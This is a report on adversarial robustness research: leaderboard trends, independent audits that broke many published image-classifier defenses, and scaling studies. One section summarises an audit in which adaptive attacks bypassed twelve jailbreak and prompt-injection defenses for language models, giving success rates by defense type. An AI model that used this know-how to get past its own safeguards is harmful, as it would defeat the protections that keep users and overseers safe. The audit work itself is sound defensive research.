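Two other tests have results from both late 2020 and more recent years, which help show whether the slowdown is specific to one table on one leaderboard. The first uses CIFAR-100 with the same budget of 8/255. The second uses CIFAR-10 again but limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. The square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values must not exceed 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the second test, the 2020 figure comes from an archived RobustBench page, and the recent figure is the score that *MeanSparse* reports for a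 model before modifying it.

| Test | Best in late 2020 | Best recent result | Gain in points | Share of remaining error eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 65.87% | 73.71% | 7.8 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 80.53% | 84.97% | 4.4 | 23% |
| CIFAR-100, limit on each pixel | 36.88% | 42.66% | 5.8 | 9% |

Remaining error has fallen at the same rate on the two CIFAR-10 tests and more slowly on CIFAR-100, where the record dates from 2023. Progress on CIFAR-100 has also slowed in percentage points. The record rose by 8.5 points between ICML 2019 and October 2020, but by only 5.8 over nearly three years after that. The pattern on the main leaderboard is therefore not just an accident of one test, although many of the same research groups and methods produced the results on all three.

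ImageNet is a harder and more realistic collection, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the leaderboard halves the budget to 4/255. *MeanSparse* reports raising one model's accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12% under AutoAttack. Since stronger attacks erased the method's gains in all three cases above, 59.56% is the safer figure. There are too few past results to measure a trend. *RobustBench* listed only six ImageNet models in 2021, and Bunzel counted 30 in 2026, with an average robust accuracy of 46.7%.

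All these scores also depend heavily on the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested small networks on CIFAR-10 at four budgets. With multi-step adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.95% at the smallest budget and 11.48% at the largest. A record at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would withstand perturbations a few times larger.

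A certification method proves that no change within the budget can alter a model's answer on a given photograph. The model's certified robustness is the share of photographs that it gets right and for which the method finds such a proof. This is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while a score from attacks is an upper limit because attacks can miss harmful changes.

The main leaderboard includes one model with a certified figure, from ICLR 2020. A proof shows that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack shows that it is at most 32.64%, so the uncertainty is only 40 photographs. Attacks alone can't establish robust accuracy that precisely. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly, less than half the accuracy of the 2024 record model.

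Certification is less informative for models not trained for it, because it often greatly underestimates their robustness. The leaderboard's maintainers therefore decided to measure only upper limits on robustness, so their table cannot show how much certified robustness has improved since 2020. It also gives no guaranteed minimum for the model with the headline figure of 73.71%.

### What the score leaves out

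The budget excludes most ways to alter a picture, such as rotating it, changing its colours, or putting a conspicuous sticker on the object before it is photographed. In 2021, the maintainers named stickers, changes to a few pixels, and kinds of change absent from a model's training as possible subjects for future leaderboards. A model can have the top score on their test without being particularly resistant to any of these other attacks.

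Some evidence suggests that the gains extend beyond the exact test. When the maintainers compared the models they had collected by 2021, those with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more robust on similar photographs from other sources and more accurate on pictures with ordinary defects such as blur and noise. This makes it unlikely that researchers had merely adapted their models to the 10,000 test photographs. But these checks used the same kind of attack or no attack, so they do not measure robustness to new kinds of attack.

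An average can also hide weak classes. The maintainers found that robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was especially poor for deer. An attacker who can choose the target would start with the weakest class.

An attacker usually needs only one success, and is likely to get it even without choosing images carefully. Suppose someone has full access to the 2024 record model and ten photographs drawn at random from the same population as the test set. The chance that the model correctly classifies all ten under attack is $0.7371^{10}$, or about 5%. For the 2018 model it was about 0.03%. This is a large relative improvement, but the attacker would still fool the 2024 model at least once about 95% of the time.

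A deployed system may be harder to attack than a model on the leaderboard because outsiders usually cannot see its parameters. It may also be easier to attack because the attacker does not have to keep changes to the input small. The leaderboard's maintainers warn that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe to use in the real world.

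## Checking which published defenses survive independent attack

The RobustBench leaderboard lists 98 models, while researchers have published perhaps 1,500 papers proposing defenses. For most of those papers, the only evidence of robustness is the authors' own testing. A few groups have independently attacked published defenses and found that many of the defenses they tested were far weaker than claimed.

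### Why a weak defense can look strong

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack was poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a common reason why researchers wrongly conclude that the model is robust. Most attacks on image classifiers use the model's gradient to find changes to an image, within a size limit, that cause a misclassification. Some defenses make the gradient useless, so the attack fails even though just as many of these changes still exist.

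Athalye and colleagues called this problem obfuscated gradients and found three causes. The defense may include a step such as rounding, which blocks the gradient as MeanSparse does, leaving it missing or wrong. It may alter every image at random before classifying it, which makes the gradient random too, so a gradient calculated for one alteration is a poor guide to the next. Or it may run the image through a network many times in a row, so the effects multiply and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows enormously.

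An attack can also fail because nobody adapted it to the defense, so researchers who run only ready-made attacks learn only that those attacks fail. Researchers design an adaptive attack after the defense is complete, using full knowledge of how it works and observing only the limits in the threat model.

Testing a defense with an adaptive attack does not always reveal how weak it is. Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, like the level on a thermometer, so an attacker has no smooth gradient to follow. The paper reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a model trained against an attack designed for this encoding. A better attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

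In the original results, a black-box attack reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have been a poor one. An evaluation is equally suspect if a one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack, or if a much larger budget does not help the attacker.

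### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

Some defenses try to detect altered images and reject them instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) audited the ten methods in the first seven papers that took this approach. Six of the ten were much less effective than their authors believed, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Against an attacker who did know, five added no robustness and three added only a little. The other two helped only on simple datasets.

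One of these detectors caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector and the classifier together, they succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger on average. They measured the size of the change instead of accuracy under a fixed limit on that size, so their audit does not show how much robust accuracy each method claimed and how much it kept under attack.

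Athalye and colleagues used the clearest selection rule of any audit. They took every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. There were nine, of which seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Six of the nine have comparable figures for claimed and remaining accuracy:

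| Defense | Test images | Claimed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, half the usual budget | 16% | 15% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |

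Of the other three defenses, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network had 0% accuracy under attack, a detector had 5%, and Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one produced by another network, had 55%.

Only the two forms of adversarial training kept their claimed robustness. A defense can survive an audit without being useful, though, and the cascade version had claimed very little. It keeps 15% accuracy at a budget where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%.

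### The two audits of 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. They chose each defense to illustrate a different idea and reported the results for every one they selected. They defeated all thirteen, and most added no robustness at all. The researchers behind twelve of the defenses agreed that the attacks worked. Carlini (2020) says in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he and his three co-authors spent two months on the project.

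One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately makes a network's output change so erratically that its gradients are useless. A version with adversarial training had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%. A detector called The Odds are Odd went from catching 71.4% of attacks to catching none. Another defense used so much randomness that it misread unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defense misread it.

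The other audit that year was much larger. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, mostly from recent conferences. They used the original models where they could and retrained others from published code. Several authors did not reply or could not supply a model or code.

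AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models that did not use randomness. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. But in Croce and Hein's main table, which covers 46 of these models, the median loss is only about 4 points, and 40 models kept more than half of their claimed robust accuracy. Defenses that used randomness did worse, and only one of the six tested on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget kept more than half.

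The highest claims were the least reliable. The main table has 25 models tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, four of the five with the highest claimed robustness scored below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' 2018 method. The top claim was 68.7%, from a paper posted in September 2019, and AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%. No model on the leaderboard scored above 68.7% under testing until ICML 2023, so anyone judging progress by published claims in 2019 would have overestimated it by about four years.

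The same 25 models include Mądry and colleagues' own adversarially trained model, with an originally reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. The papers for 16 of the other 24 claimed a higher figure, but only nine of the 24 outperformed Mądry and colleagues' model when Croce and Hein tested them all in the same way.

Some of the failures were nearly total, and peer review had not caught them. RobustBench lists a defense from ICCV 2019, a computer vision conference, with a robust accuracy of 0.28%, compared with the 32.32% claimed in its paper. Another, from ICLR 2020, has 0.26% instead of the claimed 15.5%. A third, a larger k-Winners-Take-All network also from ICLR 2020, has 7.40% and is the defense that prompted the leaderboard's warning about blocked gradients. All three classify at least 79% of unaltered photographs correctly, so ordinary use would not reveal the problem.

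### Sabre and its four versions

Sabre is a defense that tries to remove an attacker's changes from an image before classifying it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted it for 2024. The Sabre paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time at a budget of 8/255. That would mean a robust accuracy of 89%, about 15 points above the current best figure on the leaderboard.

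Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced Sabre's reported robustness to a mistake in the code that tested the defense. The code replaced Sabre's useful gradient with a much worse approximation. After he corrected one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

The authors then released three more versions of Sabre. The first added a rounding step that the paper had not mentioned, the second changed it, and the third removed it. Carlini defeated each version with a tiny change to the test, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, 0% and 4% respectively. His final change inserted a minus sign, so Sabre is almost certainly the defense he told his audience in Vienna he could break with one character.

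Reviewers could have spotted the problem from the numbers in the paper. A speech recogniser protected by Sabre was more accurate under a 20-step attack (95.68%) than on unaltered recordings (83.57%). The paper also reported about 93% accuracy on images when an attacker could change each pixel by up to half the brightness range. Changes that large can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier should do better than guessing.

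Sabre's authors replied that it removes noise from all inputs and filters noisier ones more strongly, which could explain the better results under attack. They accepted that a harmful change must exist at the larger budget but said a particular attack might not find it. That is true, but it undermines their claim, because they had inferred from failed attacks that few harmful changes existed.

They had also used "adaptive attack" differently, to mean running several standard attacks and choosing the most effective one for each input. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the paper's scope.

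### How many defenses still run

Auditors can only test a defense if they can get it to work. For AutoAdvExBench, a test of whether language models can break defenses by themselves, Carlini and colleagues tried to run the 211 distinct defenses for which they found public code. They spent a few hours on each and succeeded with only 46 papers, or 22%. Some papers had several versions or defenses, so this gave them 51 programs to test.

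Most of the others failed for mundane reasons, such as outdated software libraries or missing training instructions. Outsiders can no longer easily check most of these papers, though Carlini and colleagues stress that the failures do not make the papers wrong.

The best language model agent reduced accuracy to less than half its original level for 11 of the 51 programs. The other 40 were not necessarily robust, because the agent got only 31 of the 51 to run in the form it needed and obtained usable gradients for only 22. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack in their benchmark is not conclusive evidence against a defense, because they may have used poor settings or simplified it. The agents used language models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

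*AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective, equivalent to about 2% of the 1,652 papers that might propose a defense. Independent researchers may have broken others that this count misses, but most published defenses have probably never faced a serious attack from anyone except their authors.

### Twelve defenses for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is a similar audit of twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Most of the papers introducing these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues used automated searches that repeatedly adjusted an attack based on the results, and over 500 people competed to break some of the defenses by hand.

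| How the defenses work | Number | Success rate of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding instructions to the prompt | 3 | 95% or more |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering inputs or outputs with a separate model | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Running a hidden check for injected instructions | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

Two of the defenses that add instructions let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, the original type of test, but more than 95% of the adaptive attacks. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Even the automated results may therefore overstate how well some defenses work.

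These percentages are not comparable with robust accuracy on images. The attackers had a lot of computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also say the twelve defenses cannot be ranked because the tests differed.

### Why the survival rates cannot be combined

In the next table, a defense survives if it kept more than half of its claimed robustness under independent attack. Where the auditors did not report comparable figures, the table uses their verdict. For the ten detectors, it uses the results on colour photographs.

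| Audit | How the auditors chose defenses | Tested | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | First seven papers on detection | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Athalye and colleagues | Every eligible defense at one conference | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Accepted papers illustrating distinct ideas | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Croce and Hein, without randomness | Recent papers with an obtainable model | 46 | 40 | 87% |
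| Croce and Hein, with randomness | Recent papers with an obtainable model | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Carlini on Sabre | One paper with visible warning signs | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Nasr and colleagues | A variety of language model defenses | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The rows total 43 survivors out of 97, or 44%. Without Croce and Hein's audit, the total is 2 out of 45, or 4%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many published defenses work.

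Auditors often choose defenses they expect to break. Tramèr and colleagues did not hide unfavourable results, but they picked k-Winners-Take-All because it deliberately disrupts gradients, which earlier work had called a fundamental flaw, and The Odds are Odd because it relied on what they considered a common misconception. When they expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they kept only one.

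Publication adds to this bias. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defense enough for a paper, so published audits tend to break many at once. Someone who spends a month attacking a defense and fails has even less to publish. If these failed attacks were reported, the measured survival rate would be higher.

Croce and Hein's figure is probably too high for other reasons. Many of the models they tested used variations on adversarial training, the one approach that had repeatedly held up, and they did not design a new attack for each model. Researchers who never supplied a model may also have had weaker defenses than those who did, although nobody has checked.

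A paper's defense can fail one audit and survive another. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defenses, including one from ICLR 2020 that changes the training loss. In Croce and Hein's audit, a version with adversarial training added counts as a survivor because its robust accuracy fell only from the claimed 55.0% to 43.48%. Ordinary adversarial training, which others had developed, scores slightly higher on its own, so the defense kept most of its claimed robustness only because it included that method.

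Athalye and colleagues' audit is the least affected by selection, because it covered every eligible paper at one conference. But nine papers are too few to show much about other venues and years. If they were a random sample from a larger group, two survivors out of nine would be consistent with a true survival rate anywhere from 3% to 60%.

### What a random audit would need

To measure the survival rate properly, auditors would need a list of every defense published in some period. The 1,652 candidates from *AutoAdvExBench* would be a good start, after removing the papers that do not propose a defense. The auditors would then draw papers at random, before reading their claims. They would have to decide whether to sample papers or ideas, because papers that share an idea would probably all survive or all fail.

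The usual formula for the size of a random sample is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $p$ is the true survival rate and $m$ is the acceptable margin of error, at 95% confidence. The largest sample is necessary when $p$ is 0.5. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires 96 defenses, about seven times as many as Tramèr and colleagues tested.

Checking 96 defenses would take a lot of work, but it is feasible. Carlini said that he could judge a new image defense within two days, so 96 would take him at most 192 working days. Another estimate comes from four people who broke thirteen defenses in two months. If they worked on nothing else, checking 96 at the same pace would take about five years of one person's time. That is less than 1% of the labour behind the latest year of papers on adversarial examples, even if each author spent only a month on each paper.

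Code that no longer runs is a more serious obstacle. Suppose auditors drew 100 defenses, got 22 to run, and found that 5 survived. The survival rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the other 78 were robust, to 83%, if all of them were. The auditors would therefore have to rebuild many defenses from the papers or get help from the authors, and report separately any they could not test.

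Auditors would need to decide in advance what counts as survival and spend a similar amount of effort on every defense. A defense that survives two weeks of attacks might still fail in the third, so the results should include how long the auditors attacked each defense. They should also publish the attacks that failed, which auditors have rarely had a reason to do so far.

### Whether testing has improved

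Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no researchers tested their own defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Code also became easier to get. Four of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018 had complete public code at the time of the audit, while all thirteen in the 2020 audit had code that was public or available on request.

In his 2020 essay, Carlini wrote that he had expected to find defenses "undeniably" improved since the ICLR 2018 audit. Instead, he and his co-authors broke every defense they selected, for much the same reasons as before. Some papers argued at length that their results did not come from misleading gradients, but he found that misleading gradients were the cause. He credited researchers with trying to attack their own defenses, but said he did not know whether defenses were improving.

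The survival rates cannot settle this either, because the fall from 22% in 2018 to 0% in 2020 may only reflect differences in how the auditors chose their targets.

The RobustBench leaderboard gives better evidence of improvement. In Croce and Hein's 2020 audit, the developers' own tests were at least as strong as AutoAttack for only one of 49 models. RobustBench now ranks 16 models by a figure below their AutoAttack score, and for 12 of them the lower figure came from the developers' own tests, which were stronger than the leaderboard's. But 11 of those 12 models come from three papers, so this shows what careful researchers do rather than what is normal. Sabre passed peer review several years after AutoAttack became available.

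Nasr and colleagues argue that adaptive testing of language model defenses is worse than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade ago. That claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that almost no image defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017. But many researchers now test language model defenses on fixed lists of old attacks, a bad habit also found in work on image defenses. Automated attacks on language models are also slower and less reliable than those on images, so discovering that a defense is weak takes more work.

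## Separating better methods from more computing power and data

Mądry and colleagues set the first record on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with a WideResNet-34-10, a common type of image network whose name gives its depth (34 layers) and width (10 times the basic design). They trained it on only the dataset's own 50,000 training photographs. The current record model is a WideResNet-94-16, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images, generated by another program to resemble CIFAR-10 photographs. Better methods explain some of the rise from 44.04% to 73.71%, but the newer network was also much larger and trained with thousands of times more images. According to the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, every record after the first used either synthetic images or photographs from outside the CIFAR-10 training set.

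### The same network without extra images

Holding the network and the data fixed removes two of these advantages. The leaderboard has 20 models that use a WideResNet-34-10 and no extra images of either kind. The table shows those that beat every earlier model in this group.

| Source of the entry | Best known robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 44.04% | – |
| ICML 2019 | 53.08% | 9.04 |
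| ICML 2020 | 53.51% | 0.43 |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 56.17% | 2.66 |
| Preprint, November 2021 | 56.94% | 0.77 |
| ECCV 2022 | 58.04% | 1.10 |

The two entries from 2024 scored lower, at 57.30% and 57.09%. The best score on this network therefore rose by 14.00 points, while the overall record rose by 29.67. The difference of 15.67 points is a rough estimate of what larger networks and more data contributed.

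The largest gain came from TRADES, a method published at ICML 2019. Ordinary adversarial training penalises a wrong label on an attacked picture, whereas TRADES penalises mistakes on the unaltered picture and adds a second penalty when an attack changes the network's answer. Most later record-setting models used TRADES.

Some of the 14.00 points may come from longer training or better tuning instead of new ideas. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) illustrates how much tuning can matter. It raised robust accuracy on ImageNet photographs by about 12 points with the same network and three changes to the training settings: increasing the perturbation budget gradually, distorting the training pictures less and penalising large parameters more heavily.

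The estimate can also understate the gains from better methods, because the comparison leaves out new ways to make or use synthetic images. One of the 2024 entries, for example, scored only 57.09% on the WideResNet-34-10 without extra images, but the same paper reached 67.73% on a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images. The previous best for that network with the same number of images was 67.31%.

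Methods tested on the fixed network had gained 12.13 of the 14.00 points by NeurIPS 2020 and have gained only 1.87 since, while the overall record has risen by 7.84 points since October 2020. Carlini's remark that robustness had levelled off since 2020 therefore fits the fixed network much better than the record. However, researchers also had less reason to compete without synthetic images once these had proved so useful, which may partly explain the slowdown on the fixed network.

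### What extra images and larger networks added

Some papers on the leaderboard include comparisons that change only the data or only the network. In the preprint behind the October 2020 record, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without extra photographs and 65.87% with them. Enlarging the network alone helped much less. In a March 2022 preprint, replacing a WideResNet-34-10 with a WideResNet-70-16 raised the score from 56.26% to 57.61%, with no extra images in either case.

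Synthetic images have largely replaced extra photographs. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) found that a small network trained with them was more robust than a network with 16 times as many parameters trained without them. The program that makes the images can learn from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs alone, so this improvement requires more computation but no new photographs.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) set the ICML 2023 record mainly by replacing the image generator in an earlier training method. Image quality was measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The new generator reduced FID from 3.17 to 1.97, a difference that people could not see. It also generated images for a specified class, whereas the earlier method had to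 label its images afterwards.

Their results make it possible to divide the improvement over the earlier method into steps. An epoch here means training on 50,000 images, regardless of how many are available.

| Network and training | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, old generator, 1 million images, 800 epochs | 60.73% | – |
| The same with the new generator | 63.96% | 3.23 |
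| 50 million images, 1,600 epochs and larger batches | 67.17% | 3.21 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2,000 epochs and smaller batches | 70.69% | 3.52 |

By this division, a better generator accounts for about a third of the gain, and more images, longer training and a larger network account for the rest. Taking the steps in another order could change the shares, because a large network benefits more when it has plenty of images.

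### A formula for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how robust a model would be from its size and training data. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of seven levels of quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. One of their versions is equivalent to

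$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on test photographs, which combines its performance with and without an attack. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and $F$ is their FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images of the same quality. The fit gave constants of $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$ and $E = 0.48$, and exponents of $\alpha = 0.24$ for network size and $\beta = 0.23$ for the number of images. It also gave $\zeta = -0.28$ and $\epsilon = 0.16$, which describe the effect of image quality.

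Because the exponents are so small, halving the first term takes a network 18 times larger, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Training compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so halving both takes about 370 times as much. Each step of adversarial training already takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step, because the program has to attack every image in ten steps before learning from it.

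The law also showed that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their compute. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the earlier 70.69% with 20% less training compute by using a smaller network and more images. With the same compute as Wang and colleagues, they reached 71.59% with a network less than a third the size. That comparison matches compute but not data, since the smaller network had 300 million synthetic images and the older one 50 million. The record of 73.71% took roughly seven times as much compute as either of these two networks, so most of its three-point lead over Wang and colleagues came from scale.

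Bartoldson and colleagues converted predicted loss, $L$, into accuracy with a second fitted formula, accuracy $= 1.2575 - 0.7496L$. It gives a maximum of about 90% with perfect synthetic images and about 84% with images as good as the best they had. They estimated that, even with unlimited perfect data, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the compute used for their record. This would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

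The law predicts accuracy well close to the data used to fit it. It gives about 74% for the size and training set of the record model, which was larger than any network used in the fit. Predictions much further from the data are less reliable. A more complicated version of the law gives a maximum accuracy of about 87%. The three versions that Bartoldson and colleagues tried give accuracies from about 79% to 88% for $10^{25}$ operations and one of the better image generators. All of these figures assume the same training method, and a better one could change the law's constants.

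### Why other scaling studies disagree

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues were even more pessimistic in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and found that the best robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.01. Ten times as much compute would therefore raise robust accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%.

The best model from Debenedetti and colleagues scored 60.14%. Bartoldson and colleagues' record took about 34 times as much compute as the largest training run in that study. By this rule, that much compute should have produced about 62%, but the record was more than 11 points higher. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than 1 million synthetic images, so their result applies only to increasing compute without adding data. However, they noticed that compute helped more in the models trained with synthetic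 images.

Their study also shows how hard it can be to compare methods fairly. They rebuilt a published training method from its description and code, using the same network and the same numbers of synthetic images and epochs. The original paper reported 63.58%, but they got 59.92% and could not find the reason. This 3.66-point shortfall is larger than the fixed network's total gain since 2020.

The balance between data and network size can differ for other kinds of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing vision models on pictures with visible alterations, such as geometric patterns laid over the image. The attacks' success rate was 3.2 points lower with ten times more training data and 13.4 points lower with a network ten times larger. Larger models in the sample also tended to have more training data,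 so these two figures partly measure the same thing. The most robust model was trained on a carefully selected dataset and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times more data.

Scale looks more helpful in a recent study of language models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used adversarial training on spam filters built from language models and measured the compute needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10%. A model ten times larger needed about four times as much. This compute fell from about 0.3% of the amount used to build the model for the smallest to 0.03% for the largest. This doesn't contradict the image results, because the study measured the compute needed to reach one fairly modest target on an easy task, not how close a model can get to perfect robustness. When training used a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target.

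Attackers can also use more compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) points out that many attacks succeed more often when they run for longer, so an experiment with a fixed attack supports only limited conclusions about how scale affects robustness.

### Reporting progress at fixed compute and data

Debenedetti and colleagues note that none of the popular robustness benchmarks takes training cost into account. The leaderboard gives the network and usually the number of synthetic images, but not the compute. A researcher who wants to show that a method is better, and not just bigger, could report it as follows:

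1. **Fix the resources in advance.** Choose a standard network, a set of training images and a limit on total training compute, including the attack steps. Do this at several scales, since a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, tested their method on standard networks with 1 million, 20 million and 50 million synthetic images.
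2. **Retrain the older method under the same conditions.** Give it as many tuning runs as the new one, and check the result against its published score. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports 61.32% with 200,000 images and compares this with 61.38% for an older model that used 100 million. The leaderboard gives that older model 63.38%, so the new method did not come as close as the comparison suggests.
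3. **Train each model several times.** Wang and colleagues trained one network five times and got a standard deviation of 0.12 points. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), a new loss raised the average over three runs from 55.19% to 55.79% on the same network. The gain is small, but it is more than four times its standard error.
4. **Use the same attack and the full test set.** Add an adaptive attack if the new method does anything that could mislead a standard one.
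5. **Report the compute saved as well as the points gained.** "The same score with 20% less compute" describes an improvement in method that a leaderboard position would hide.

Researchers who work on low-compute adversarial training already do much of this. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses a benchmark that fixes the network and sets training at 100 epochs. Its method averaged 50.45% over four runs, 0.46 points above the best published method of its kind. That score is more than 20 points below the leaderboard record, but it is better evidence of an improved method than many higher scores.

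### The highest realistic score

In the study that put average human accuracy at 90.46%, Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered photograph as valid if at least two of the four participants (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. They classed the other 727 photographs as invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. For instance, one altered photograph of a horse looked like a dog.

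Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Of the model's 26.29 points of error, about 7 came from pictures that no longer matched their labels, and 19 were real mistakes. A model that made none of those mistakes would score about 93% on the original test.

Neither 90% nor 93% is a strict limit. Only three people took part, and the attack targeted the model, so an attack designed to fool people might have lowered their scores further. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) cites a dataset in which people gave uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images, even before any attack. But ordinary classifiers match 99.5% of the official labels, so a model can sometimes learn labels that people find doubtful.

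*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates much lower limits, roughly 67% to 75%, for CIFAR-10 and another image dataset. These limits apply to provable robustness, and the CIFAR-10 calculation uses a perturbation budget of only 2/255. That calculation also does not account for whether the label is correct, so it does not set a maximum for leaderboard scores.

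The ceiling also depends on the kind of attack. When Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people pictures covered with geometric patterns, accuracy stayed above 93% even at the hardest level, so nearly all of a model's errors on that test are on pictures that people can recognize.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 90% is a reasonable maximum, with a plausible range of 87% to 93%. The field has covered 53% of the distance from the 2018 score to 100%, and 65% of the distance to 90%. Across the plausible range of maximums, the 65% figure varies from 61% to 69%.

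## Comparing research effort with results

Progress on the main robustness test has slowed since 2020, while the number of papers has kept growing. Economists combine trends like these in a measure called research productivity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define it through this equation:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

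Research productivity is progress divided by effort. If progress stays the same while effort rises tenfold, productivity falls to a tenth of its old level.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a computer chip to double about every two years, which the paper treats as steady growth of 35% a year. It measures effort by dividing research spending by the prevailing wage, which gives the number of researchers the money could have employed. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose more than 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or by half about every ten years. The paper also finds that research productivity in the US economy as a whole fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s.

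### Objections to the method

The result depends on how much each idea is assumed to achieve. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues try assuming instead that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021). Chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, so on this assumption research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. The transistor counts fit both assumptions equally well. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

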